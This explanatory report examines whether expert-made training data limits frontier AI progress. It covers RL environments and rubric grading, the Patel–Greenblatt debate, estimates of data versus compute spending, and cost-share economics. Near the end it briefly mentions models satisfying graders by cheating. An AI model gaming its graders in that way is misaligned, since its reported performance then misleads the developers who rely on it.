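# Whether expert-labelled data limits frontier AI progress despite its small share of spending

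## What expert data is and why its importance is disputed

Expert data is training material that AI companies pay skilled people to make. A programmer might write a coding task and the tests a correct solution must pass, or a physician might list what a good answer to a patient's question must contain. The companies that build the most capable AI models (often called frontier laboratories) buy a great deal of this material, but they spend many times more on compute, the computing power that trains models and runs experiments. Some observers conclude from this small share that expert data has little effect on the speed of AI progress. Others think progress would stall without it. The answer affects forecasts, because if progress has to wait for human experts, extra chips and AI systems that do AI research will speed it up less than one would expect.

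### The stages of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights. In pre-training, the model goes through an enormous body of text in small pieces called tokens, predicts each one, and changes its weights slightly after every error. In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel puts the amount of text at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Most of it comes from the web and was not written to train models.

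Post-training then makes the model useful and skilled, and most of the paid experts work at this stage. The simplest thing they produce is a demonstration, in which an expert writes out a good answer or records the steps of a task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict these demonstrations just as it learned to predict web text. Demonstrations can supply what the web lacks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of a developer whose data includes finished financial models in Excel but no step-by-step record of how to build one. Experts also make comparisons, marking the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like that one.

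The rest of the experts' work feeds reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and learns from their scores. According to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, an RL environment determines what actions the model can take and what each action does. The environment might be a code repository or a copy of a Bloomberg terminal. A task consists of a prompt and a grader that scores the result. Some graders are programs that check a number against the correct answer. When a task has no single correct answer, the grader is usually a second model that scores the result against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer.

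RL needs attempts that differ in quality, because the model learns nothing if they all fail or all succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 per cent of attempts before they would use a task. Patel argues in the June essay that, because RL can only reinforce a solution the model already has some chance of finding, the laboratories need large numbers of expert demonstrations in every field where they want RL to work.

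Laboratories make some of this material in-house and buy the rest from environment start-ups or from firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which recruit the experts. Forethought notes that data-labelling firms that once relied on online crowds now look for credentialed specialists.

### One task, from a banker to a model update

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) documents an example from investment banking in unusual detail. Handshake's AI division had bankers build 100 tasks that imitate the work of junior staff. One task is to build a merger model, a spreadsheet that combines the accounts of two companies, for a possible purchase of the software firm PagerDuty by its larger peer Datadog. The model should show whether the deal would raise or lower Datadog's earnings per share if Datadog paid in cash, in stock, or half and half.

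For each task, a banker with at least two years' experience writes a prompt close to a request that a senior colleague once made. The banker then does the job, which takes five hours on average and up to 21, and compares the result with an AI agent's attempt at the same prompt. The banker uses that comparison to write a rubric with an average of 150 criteria, each of which a deliverable passes or fails. One criterion for a merger model required the spreadsheet to show $30 million of pre-tax cost savings in the first year, which was 75 per cent of the $40 million expected annually. The banker weights each criterion from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical). A second banker reviews everything, the two revise until both are satisfied, and two more bankers must accept the task. The bankers put in over 5,700 hours, or about 57 for every accepted task.

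Writing criteria that a machine can apply is a skill of its own. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Surge test theirs. The expert grades a sample answer by hand, checks that the grading model reaches the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the verdict should change and checks that it does. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grading model marked the words "his heart" as a violation, so the expert had to define alliteration as poets use the term.

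Once the rubric exists, no banker needs to look at the attempts. A model works on the task in a sealed computer environment and saves its files. A grading agent opens them, inspects the formulas, and marks each criterion *i* as passed (pᵢ = 1) or failed (pᵢ = 0). With wᵢ as the weight, the score is

score = 100 × Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

On a test set of 1,356 criteria, the grader matched the bankers' consensus 88 per cent of the time, while two bankers working separately agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 22 out of 100 on the Datadog model. It did the arithmetic in a separate program and pasted fixed numbers into the spreadsheet, so changing the purchase price would not have updated any other figure.

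The last step uses the scores to change the model's weights. Lau and colleagues intend their tasks as a test and ask developers not to train on them, but they ran a small training experiment with two open models from the Qwen 3 family. Each model made 16 attempts at every task. One of the two training methods, a variant of the GRPO algorithm, subtracts a task's average score from each attempt's score. Suppose four attempts score 10, 20, 20 and 50. The average is 25, so the last attempt gets +25 and the others get −15, −5 and −5. The update then makes the steps in the last attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. After training on 80 tasks, the smaller model's average score on the 20 tasks held back rose from 1 to 13. That is still very poor performance for a banker, but the judgment in the rubrics had carried over to tasks the model had not trained on.

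Frontier laboratories buy the same sort of work. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build the matching Excel models, about one a week. A reviewer sent back corrections before the work entered OpenAI's systems.

### Buying data points and researching data

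People in this debate use "data" for two activities with very different costs. A laboratory can buy individual data points, as in Project Mercury, where each additional spreadsheet takes a banker another week. It can also research how to select or generate data, then apply the method to as much material as its compute allows.

Nearly all the visible progress in pre-training has come from research. OpenWebText (2019), a public dataset, kept web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb (2025) draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Neither dataset required paying experts to write the pages.

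Similar methods are now used for expert tasks. *FinEvo* (2026) starts from 11 internal financial workbooks and has an AI model turn each into ten tasks, five in modelling and five in debugging. The model also makes the tasks harder, tries to solve them and reviews them. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), experts write down the general principles of good investment research, models write every rubric criterion, and the experts screen the drafts. Both systems still depend on material people made, but the number of tasks or rubrics can grow much faster than the hours experts put in.

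Much of the dispute depends on whether work to improve training data is counted as data or as research. In September 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment on small models which found that better text collections had cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs. The collections were mostly different selections from the same web scrapes, and the experiment did not examine expert-made data. Greenblatt counts such gains as research and argues that automated researchers could find more of them by running tests.

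The two are hard to separate in practice. Handshake's bankers, for instance, worked from criteria that a language model had drafted and from templates in which they filled in the key values. It is hard to tell how much of such a rubric is the bankers' own work, so a budget for "expert data" could include or leave out much of its cost.

### The exchange between Patel and Greenblatt

Patel and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed the question in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. They mainly talked about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems able to do AI research would build better successors, which would then do the same. Greenblatt's median guess was that fully automating this research could produce four or five years of progress in one year. Patel asked where the expert judgment would come from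 during that year.

Patel argued that much of the improvement since GPT-3 reflects an industry, worth tens of billions of dollars, that has recorded expert judgment in demonstrations and RL environments. Patel suggested that improving GPT-3.5's coding in 2022 would have been very difficult without human experts. Openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and Patel argues in the June essay that this is because rivals can copy data, but not training tricks, by querying a public model. Quick imitation is consistent with that explanation, but it isn't evidence for the importance of expert data in particular, since a model's answers also reflect what it learned from web text and from its own practice.

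Greenblatt replied that removing the last two doublings of expert-made data, which would leave a quarter of it, would not make a huge difference. In his view, RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones they want and AI systems do much of the building. Patel responded that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which builds such environments. Greenblatt guessed that laboratories spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data.

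Patel compared expert data to oil, saying that oil makes up about 1.5 per cent of GDP but that the economy would come to a halt without it. Greenblatt answered that Patel had just used spending as evidence of importance, and that by this measure compute and staff matter far more than data. The objection is fair, since Patel cannot treat a high price as proof of importance and then dismiss a low share of spending. But it only removes one argument for expert data, and the oil example still shows that a small share of spending does not prove that something is unimportant.

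After the episode Greenblatt put a number on this view. If each company's spending on having experts make or label individual data points stayed fixed at about $100 million a year, AI progress would be less than 25 per cent slower. Put differently, what would have taken 12 months would take less than 16. Greenblatt gave these reasons:

- Direct spending on data points is neither very large nor growing very fast, compared with spending on researchers and especially on compute for experiments.
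- Much of what people call better data comes from research into processes, and the researchers need to know almost nothing about the individual texts.
- AI is especially good at speeding up the production of data, so better AI and better methods explain most of the improvement in RL environments.
- Most labelling takes generally decent judgment, and the labeller need not know more than the model.
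- Skills carry over to fields with few labels of their own: Anthropic does not seem to hire large numbers of mathematicians or cybersecurity experts as labellers, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

The estimate is a considered guess with no published calculation behind it. During the podcast, Greenblatt sketched an experiment that would provide evidence about it. One team would post-train a model using today's methods and very few experts, while another would use 2024 methods and many experts. Both teams would have the internet's text. Greenblatt expects the team with today's methods to do quite well.

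### Three versions of the question

Patel and Greenblatt were partly answering different questions. One can ask what would happen if expert data disappeared, if its amount were cut or frozen, or if it grew more slowly than compute.

The oil comparison is about losing an input entirely. An economy with no oil stops, and perhaps a laboratory with no demonstrations, rubrics or expert-built tasks would stop too, or have only what its models could make themselves. Even if that is right, we can infer little from it about a laboratory that loses a tenth of its expert data, or half. A buyer who has to cut back gives up the least useful purchases first, so a partial cut may do little harm even if losing everything would be ruinous.

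Greenblatt's estimate is about a freeze. Under the $100 million cap, a company that would otherwise have spent $1 billion would lose nine-tenths of its budget, but it could keep the experts it valued most and use AI-made tasks for the rest. So Patel could be right that progress needs expert data, and Greenblatt could also be right that a freeze would slow it by less than a quarter. Greenblatt also gives no time horizon. A cap that does little harm in its first year might do much more in its fifth, when the same experts' work has to serve far more compute.

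Slower growth in expert data is the scenario closest to what laboratories face. Patel mentioned it only in passing, remarking that compute is easier to scale up than data. Suppose compute grows tenfold while expert data doubles. Laboratories then have to use five times as much compute on each task, through more attempts or larger models, and at some point further attempts at the same task teach the model very little. Barber and Denain warn that without enough varied, high-quality tasks, much of the extra compute used for RL could be wasted. How soon that happens depends on how well compute, AI-made data and better methods can substitute for the missing experts.

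## What laboratories spend on expert data and on compute

Greenblatt guesses that laboratories spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, which would make data 5 to 9 per cent of the two combined. Frontier laboratories do not publish what they spend on expert data, so checking this guess requires an estimate based on what data sellers earn, or on what the laboratories spend overall and how much of that could be data. Both methods are imprecise, and the result also depends heavily on which compute is counted.

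### What the sellers earn

The most detailed figures are for the recruiting firm Mercor. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a financial document that the news outlet The Information obtained from the company in July 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so roughly $410 million went to the experts.

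The summary describes the $614 million as growth of 70 per cent, which makes sense only as a comparison with all of 2025 and would put Mercor's revenue for that year at about $360 million. If the comparison were with the first half of 2025 alone, Mercor would have averaged $60 million a month in that period. But The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) reports that the company announced annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $500 million, or about $42 million a month, only that September. By June 2026 the annualised figure was $2 billion, and Mercor expected it to reach $2.8 billion by December. If it does, Mercor's revenue for 2026 will be around $1.8 billion, five times the year before.

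Some of that growth is business that used to go to Scale AI, for years the best-known supplier. Meta took a 49 per cent stake in Scale in June 2025, and rival laboratories left because they no longer trusted it to be neutral. Demand at Handshake tripled overnight, and its annualised revenue passed $150 million that November. Demand also jumped at Turing and Labelbox, and the annualised revenue of Micro1, a smaller firm, rose from $10 million to $100 million within the year. The growth of the suppliers that gained business therefore overstates how fast the whole market grew.

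Figures for the two older firms are less certain. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts its annualized revenue at close to $1 billion in January 2026, so Surge may have grown little in between. Most reports put Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, but Kourabi and Patel put it at more than $1.4 billion. Scale reportedly expected $2 billion for 2025, but it also sells software applications and works for governments. It told The Verge that its data and applications businesses each had nine-figure revenue, so each was below $1 billion.

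Mercor, Surge, Handshake, Micro1 and Scale's data business therefore sold at most about $2.6 billion in 2025, or $3.6 billion counting all the revenue Scale expected. Investors and industry insiders gave The Verge a much higher figure for that year, over $10 billion of spending by laboratories, nearly all of it from five or so companies. Part of the gap exists because the $2.6 billion leaves out Turing, Labelbox, the experts whom laboratories hire directly and more than 35 start-ups that Kourabi and Patel count as sellers of RL environments.

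The Verge calls the $10 billion a rough estimate, and investors in data companies have some reason to believe the market is large. Adding up sales can also count the same money twice. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, so a laboratory's payment to Scale could be counted again as revenue at Mercor. It seems safer to treat $10 billion as a high estimate than as a central one.

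Chinese laboratories spend less on data. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). They also have a growing number of domestic suppliers. In September 2026 one of these, UniPat, was less than a year old and reportedly negotiating an investment that would value it at $2.5 billion. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes single data orders of millions or tens of millions of yuan as normal. It also reports that buyers now calculate the return on each purchase, train models with and without a dataset to see whether it helped, and blacklist suppliers whose data was poor. Evidently, at least some of the data they bought earlier was of little use.

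### What the buyers spend

OpenAI spent more than $34 billion in 2025, including more than $19 billion on research and development, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). Research and development includes much more than compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* puts OpenAI's expected spending on training compute at over $9 billion in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026.

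PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast that OpenAI would spend $500 million on acquiring training data "this year", falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article leaves unclear which year this was, but the forecast almost certainly dates from 2024. The article puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $4 billion, which is close to the $3.7 billion that documents described by TechSpot show for 2024 and far below the $13.07 billion they show for 2025. "Training data" may also cover licences for existing text, such as news archives, so the amount for expert work could be well below $500 million.

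The planned decline probably did not happen. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic, and Anthropic has considered larger sums. The Information reported in September 2025, as Barber and Denain recount, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. If the 100 or so bankers in OpenAI's Project Mercury had worked full time for a year at $150 an hour, they would have cost about $30 million, so $1 billion would have paid for more than 30 such projects.

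Epoch AI has broken down the total spending of three companies. Its figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies published before their stock-market listings in January 2026. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from other costs.

| Spending in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
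|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

None of these accounts lists data spending separately, but they do put an upper limit on it. Data bought from outside falls under "other", along with marketing, rent and all remaining costs. If "other" had consisted entirely of data, data would have made up 38 per cent of combined spending on data and research compute at MiniMax and 21 per cent at Z.ai. The same calculation for Anthropic gives 41 per cent, but it also unrealistically assumes that the company paid no salaries. The true shares must be a good deal lower.

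Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, made public in October 2026, supports the press figures for 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.334 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the amended filing, gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months, which implies about $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for the year would require about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, a plausible increase from the third.

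The filing shows that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Adding the $2.4 billion from late 2025 gives about $21.2 billion for the year to September 2026, roughly the period for which the company had discussed buying $1 billion of environments. This total includes the cost of serving customers, which Anthropic does not report separately. Research took about 60 per cent of its compute in 2025. If that share held, $1 billion would be 7 per cent of combined spending on environments and research compute. But Anthropic's revenue has since grown about 13-fold, so serving customers may well take a larger share of compute now. If research took only a third, environments would make up 12 per cent. Neither percentage includes spending on demonstrations or comparisons, and nobody outside the company knows whether it spent the $1 billion.

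### Which compute to count

By contrast, Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and his co-author Zhu estimated in 2025 that data labelling had cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024, which would make data 76 per cent of the two combined. In their paper, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, they warned that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continued.

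Zhu and Kang added up revenue estimates for Scale, Surge, Mercor, Labelbox and other labelling firms, then divided the total by the reported compute cost of training top models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They acknowledge leaving out the cost of building data centres and of research done before a training run. But the comparison is lopsided, because the revenue comes from all of these firms' customers, while the compute cost covers only a few finished models.

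Final training runs are a small part of what laboratories spend on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took MiniMax's and Z.ai's research compute spending from their listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each released model needed, the efficiency of the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs accounted for 12.3 per cent of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, though much of MiniMax's figure comes from a video model whose cost is very uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6 per cent, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest of the spending went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

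Zhu and Kang's ratio of labelling costs to compute costs is 3.1. Counting all research compute lowers it to 0.3 if final runs take the same share of compute as at OpenAI, and to 0.7 if they take the same share as at MiniMax. Data then makes up 23 or 41 per cent of the combined spending instead of 76. OpenAI's own figures for 2024 allow a more direct comparison. It spent $500 million on data, roughly as much as on final runs, so data would be half of the total if only those runs were counted. With all $5 billion of research compute included, data is 9 per cent of the total.

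Zhu and Kang also compared data and compute costs for two smaller projects, using their guess that a person would charge $100 per example. The training run for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and cost about $500,000 in compute. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, 600 examples would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for compute. Zhu and Kang note that MiniMax did not publish its labelling costs, and it may have paid far less. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, which is a much cheaper way to get examples than hiring people.

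Which compute to include in the comparison depends on the question. A company reproducing a known model can skip most of the experiments, so its relevant compute cost is the final training run, and human data could easily cost more. The speed of frontier progress also depends on the experiments, because laboratories use them to decide what goes into the final run. A comparison about that speed should include all research compute but not compute for serving customers, which mostly produces answers rather than better models.

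Strictly speaking, the total should include researchers' pay. OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 was about twice its expected spending on training compute, so including all of it would roughly halve the share that goes to data. But few of the other sources separate research staff from other employees, so the estimates below compare data with research compute only.

### What the counts miss and mix together

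Data companies' sales figures exclude what laboratories spend on experts they employ directly. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI is building its own human data team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and that xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it was founded. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently been bringing substantially more of this work in-house. Because these experts' pay is recorded under staff, a laboratory that hired experts it used to get through data companies would record lower spending on data even if it bought as much expert time as before.

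The price of data also includes some compute. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports Mercor's statement that it spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries. Contractors receive about two thirds of revenue, so the salaries are presumably those of Mercor's own employees. Unless Mercor is spending investors' money on them, inference and salaries must fit into the remaining third, which limits inference to at most a quarter of revenue. Conversely, when a laboratory uses its own chips to generate synthetic tasks, the cost counts as research compute.

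Laboratories buy some tasks to test their models rather than train them. For RL environments, excluding these purchases would probably lower estimates of training spending only slightly. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Mercor sells both training data and evaluation, in unknown proportions.

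Laboratories' spending is becoming harder to estimate from sellers' revenue because sellers increasingly serve other kinds of customers. About 9 per cent of Mercor's revenue already comes from outside the foundation-model companies, and even those companies include newcomers that are not at the frontier, such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Mercor expects to earn more from start-ups and large corporations than from model developers by 2028, and less than a third of its revenue from the developers by 2030. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that it raised the money in November 2026 to sell evaluation and training to businesses in every industry. It also plans an office in Asia, where it is looking for customers among Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. In a few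 years, rapid growth at Mercor could be very weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic spends.

### The share from 2024 to 2026

A usable series of spending figures starts in 2024. Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. But they attribute the 88-fold figure to Mercor's growth from almost nothing, so it can hardly describe total spending on labelling. Scale and Surge alone took in nearly $1.9 billion in 2024. If their revenue had also grown 88-fold, they would have taken in only about $21 million in 2023, far too little for a market in which Scale was already organising hundreds of thousands of workers.

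The best evidence for 2024 is OpenAI's spending of $500 million on data and $5 billion on research compute. The low estimate assumes that half of the $500 million went on licences and other material that no expert was paid to make. The high estimate uses Zhu and Kang's ratio, corrected to include all of OpenAI's research compute.

The estimates for 2025 compare the sellers' revenue with the research compute spending of the five or so companies that do most of the buying. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $13 billion on research compute. If the other three spent as much on average, the total was about $33 billion. This is a large assumption, since Google, for one, could be well above that average. The low estimate of the sellers' revenue is the $2.6 billion of sales traced above, and the high estimate is the insiders' figure of $10 billion. The central estimate of $5 billion is a judgement,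 about twice the traced sales and half the insiders' figure.

For 2026, the low estimate compares a hypothetical $1 billion of data spending by OpenAI, enough to match Anthropic's reported plans, with OpenAI's forecast of $19 billion for training. The central estimate uses Anthropic's $1 billion for environments and assumes that half of Anthropic's compute went on research. The high estimate doubles the $1 billion to allow for demonstrations, comparisons and in-house experts, and assumes that only a third of the compute went on research.

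The central estimates of the share are all near a tenth, at or slightly above the top of Greenblatt's range. They come from different companies and methods, so the differences between them are not evidence of a trend. Spending on data may have grown as fast as spending on research compute over these years, but the ranges are wide enough that the share could also have doubled or halved.

Spending on compute is set to grow very fast. When OpenAI forecast falling data costs, it planned to spend $120 billion to $160 billion on training and running models by the end of the decade. It now expects to spend $665 billion through 2030 (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*). Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In its amended filing, Anthropic disclosed purchase commitments and leases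 with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, more than three times what it spent on compute in the previous 12 months. If research gets its usual part of that capacity, Anthropic would have to more than triple its spending on expert data to keep that data's share of spending the same.

| Expert data as a share of expert data plus research compute | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
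| 2024 | 5% (OpenAI: $0.25bn of data, $5bn of compute) | 9% (OpenAI: $0.5bn, $5bn) | 23% (Zhu and Kang's ratio, with all research compute) |
| 2025 | 7% (five large buyers: $2.6bn, $33bn) | 13% (five large buyers: $5bn, $33bn) | 23% (five large buyers: $10bn, $33bn) |
| 2026 (for Anthropic, the year to September) | 5% (OpenAI: $1bn, $19bn) | 9% (Anthropic: $1bn, $10.6bn) | 22% (Anthropic: $2bn, $7.1bn) |

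## When a cost share measures an input's importance

Expert data seems to account for about a tenth of what laboratories spend on data and research compute combined. Economists know fairly precisely when a share like this measures how much an input matters. They first developed the theory for whole economies, to work out how much total output rises when one industry becomes more productive.

### Domar weights and Hulten's theorem

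In 1961 the economist Evsey Domar proposed adding up productivity gains across industries by weighting each industry's gain by its sales divided by GDP, a ratio economists now call the Domar weight. Because industries sell to one another as well as to consumers, the weights add up to more than one. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $40, the miller sells flour to a baker for $70, and the baker sells bread to the public for $100. GDP counts only the bread, so it is $100, and the weights are 0.4, 0.7 and 1. If all three businesses become 1 per cent more productive, the supply of bread grows by about 2.1 per cent, because the baker gets more bread from each sack of flour and also has more flour.

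Charles Hulten (1978) gave Domar's procedure its theoretical basis. The result, now known as Hulten's theorem, appears in this form in Baqaee and Farhi (2017), *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*:

d log Y = Σ λᵢ × d log Aᵢ, where λᵢ = pᵢyᵢ / GDP

Here Y is total output, Aᵢ is the productivity of producer *i*, pᵢ is the price of its product, yᵢ is the amount it makes, and "d log" means a small proportional change. Patel put oil at 1.5 per cent of GDP, so if oil companies got 1 per cent more oil from the same wells and workers, total output would rise by 0.015 per cent. Similarly, if an economy gets 1 per cent more of a basic input such as labour, output rises by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of national income.

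The formula is surprising because, as David Baqaee points out in EconomicDynamics (2021), it omits how easily buyers can find substitutes, how long the supply chains are and how quickly workers can change jobs. Walmart and the whole American electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4 per cent of GDP, so a 1 per cent productivity gain in either would add the same amount to national output. This is true only of small changes, as losing all electricity would do far more damage than losing Walmart.

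### Why the last dollar brings the same everywhere

The proof starts from how a sensible producer buys inputs. If a baker could get more extra bread from another dollar of flour than from another dollar of oven time, the baker could move a dollar from ovens to flour and make more bread at the same cost. A baker who has chosen well has already made every such switch, so the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of bread. The first dollar of flour was worth far more, since there is no bread without flour, but the price of flour reflects only the value of the last sack.

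The same holds across producers in a competitive economy. An airline and a chemical plant pay the same price for oil, and each buys until another barrel is worth only that price to it, so moving a barrel from one to the other would barely change the total value of what they produce.

Suppose the oil industry gets 1 per cent more oil from the same inputs. At current prices, the extra oil is worth 1 per cent of oil sales. Businesses will also rearrange the inputs they use, but the last unit of each input was already worth the same in all its uses, so small rearrangements barely change the value of output (a result known as the envelope theorem). GDP therefore rises by about 1 per cent of oil sales, which means its percentage increase is roughly oil sales divided by GDP, the Domar weight.

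Both parts of the argument hold only if producers charge what their last unit costs to make. Baqaee explains that when they charge more, spending on an input no longer equals what the input adds, and the rearrangements start to matter. Real economies can be far from this ideal. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that eliminating mark-ups would have raised American productivity by about 20 per cent in 2015.

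### From an economy to one laboratory

A single laboratory is a simpler case. Suppose it uses an amount D of data at price p_D and an amount C of compute at price p_C. If it has chosen the cheapest way to reach its current output, the last dollar brings the same in both uses:

(extra output from one more unit of data) / p_D = (extra output from one more unit of compute) / p_C

An input's output elasticity, written ε here, is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 per cent. Rearranging the equation gives

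ε_D / ε_C = (p_D × D) / (p_C × C)

so the two elasticities stand in the same ratio as the two amounts of spending. Their sum is the laboratory's returns to scale, *r*, the percentage by which output rises when all inputs rise by 1 per cent. If *s* is the share of the budget that goes to data, it follows that

ε_D = r × s

With a share of 5 per cent and *r* equal to one, 10 per cent more data adds about 0.5 per cent to output. The extra data costs 0.5 per cent of the budget, and because the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount to output, buying it has the same effect as spending 0.5 per cent more on every input. If *r* were a half, the gain would be 0.25 per cent.

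This version needs weaker assumptions than Hulten's theorem. The laboratory can sell its models above or below cost, because *s* is a share of costs, not revenue. But it must have chosen its inputs well and be able to buy as much of each as it wants at the going price.

The meaning of "output" is less clear for a laboratory. A benchmark score is a poor choice because most benchmarks have no natural zero, so a 0.5 per cent increase has no clear meaning. Revenue is easier to interpret, but it depends partly on qualities such as a pleasant tone, which expert comparisons can improve without advancing AI. For questions about progress, effective compute is a better measure. It is the amount of compute that a fixed older method would need to match the model's performance. A 0.5 per cent increase in effective compute is very small, equal to less than two days' growth for a laboratory whose effective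 compute triples every year.

The ratio of the two elasticities doesn't depend on the scale used to measure performance, because changing the scale multiplies both by the same factor. So when data's share is 5 per cent, 1 per cent more compute improves performance as much as 19 per cent more data does. When data's share is 9 per cent, it improves performance as much as 10 per cent more data does.

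### How data can break the conditions

The most important condition is that the laboratory can buy as much data as it wants. This may not hold in some specialised fields, where perhaps only a few dozen people can write good problems and all of them are busy. Quality control can also be a limit, but much of it is an expense that the cost share already includes, as part of what the laboratory pays for data. For example, Handshake's bankers spent about 57 hours on every accepted task, which would cost about $8,600 at the $150 an hour that OpenAI paid in Project Mercury.

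Time from the laboratory's own researchers is harder to buy. They have to decide which tasks the model needs, check that it can't satisfy the graders by cheating, and work out how to combine new tasks with old ones. If they are fully occupied, the laboratory will stop buying tasks even though one more would be worth more than its price, and the cost share will understate the importance of data.

Buyers' market power can make a cost share understate the importance of expert-labelled data. About five companies do most of the buying, and one that wants more oncologists may have to raise the rate for all the oncologists it already pays. Suppose it must raise pay by 1 per cent to get 2 per cent more hours. An extra hour then costs it 1.5 times the hourly rate, so it stops buying when data is still worth 1.5 times its price. A cost share of 5 per cent would then correspond to a true share of just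 over 7 per cent. A vendor's mark-up doesn't cause this distortion, because the laboratory buys less until the last task is worth the higher price.

Because laboratories can reuse data for years, a single year's spending overstates what data contributes when purchases are growing fast. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on tasks in the first year, $2 million in the second and $4 million in the third, and each task stays useful for three years. In the third year it is using tasks that cost $7 million. It uses up a third of their value, or about $2.3 million, while spending $4 million. Much of that spending is for future training. If purchases later fell, the laboratory would rely more on tasks it had bought earlier, and its spending would understate the role of data. Three years may be too long an estimate, though, because a model learns nothing more from a task once all its attempts succeed.

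Finally, a laboratory can use one dataset to train any number of models, but it can use an hour of chip time for only one. Suppose a laboratory trains five models on a $50 million dataset and spends $190 million on compute for each. Data is then 5 per cent of its total spending of $1 billion. Charging the whole dataset to one model would make data 21 per cent of that model's cost, but the correct figure for the elasticity is 5 per cent, because the laboratory weighs the cost of extra data against the combined gain across all five models.

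A dataset that costs the same however many models use it is a fixed cost. Baqaee and Farhi found that Hulten's theorem still holds with fixed costs as long as the economy remains efficient, but Baqaee adds that there is generally no reason to expect it to be. There are two reasons to doubt that the market for data is efficient. First, if a vendor sells a dataset only as a whole, a buyer may pay $1 million for something worth $10 million, so the price is only a lower bound on the dataset's value. Second, rivals can copy a public model's skills by querying it, so some of the benefit goes to companies that paid nothing for the data. Copying also spreads the benefits of compute, so it isn't clear whether it makes data's cost share understate or overstate data's importance relative to compute.

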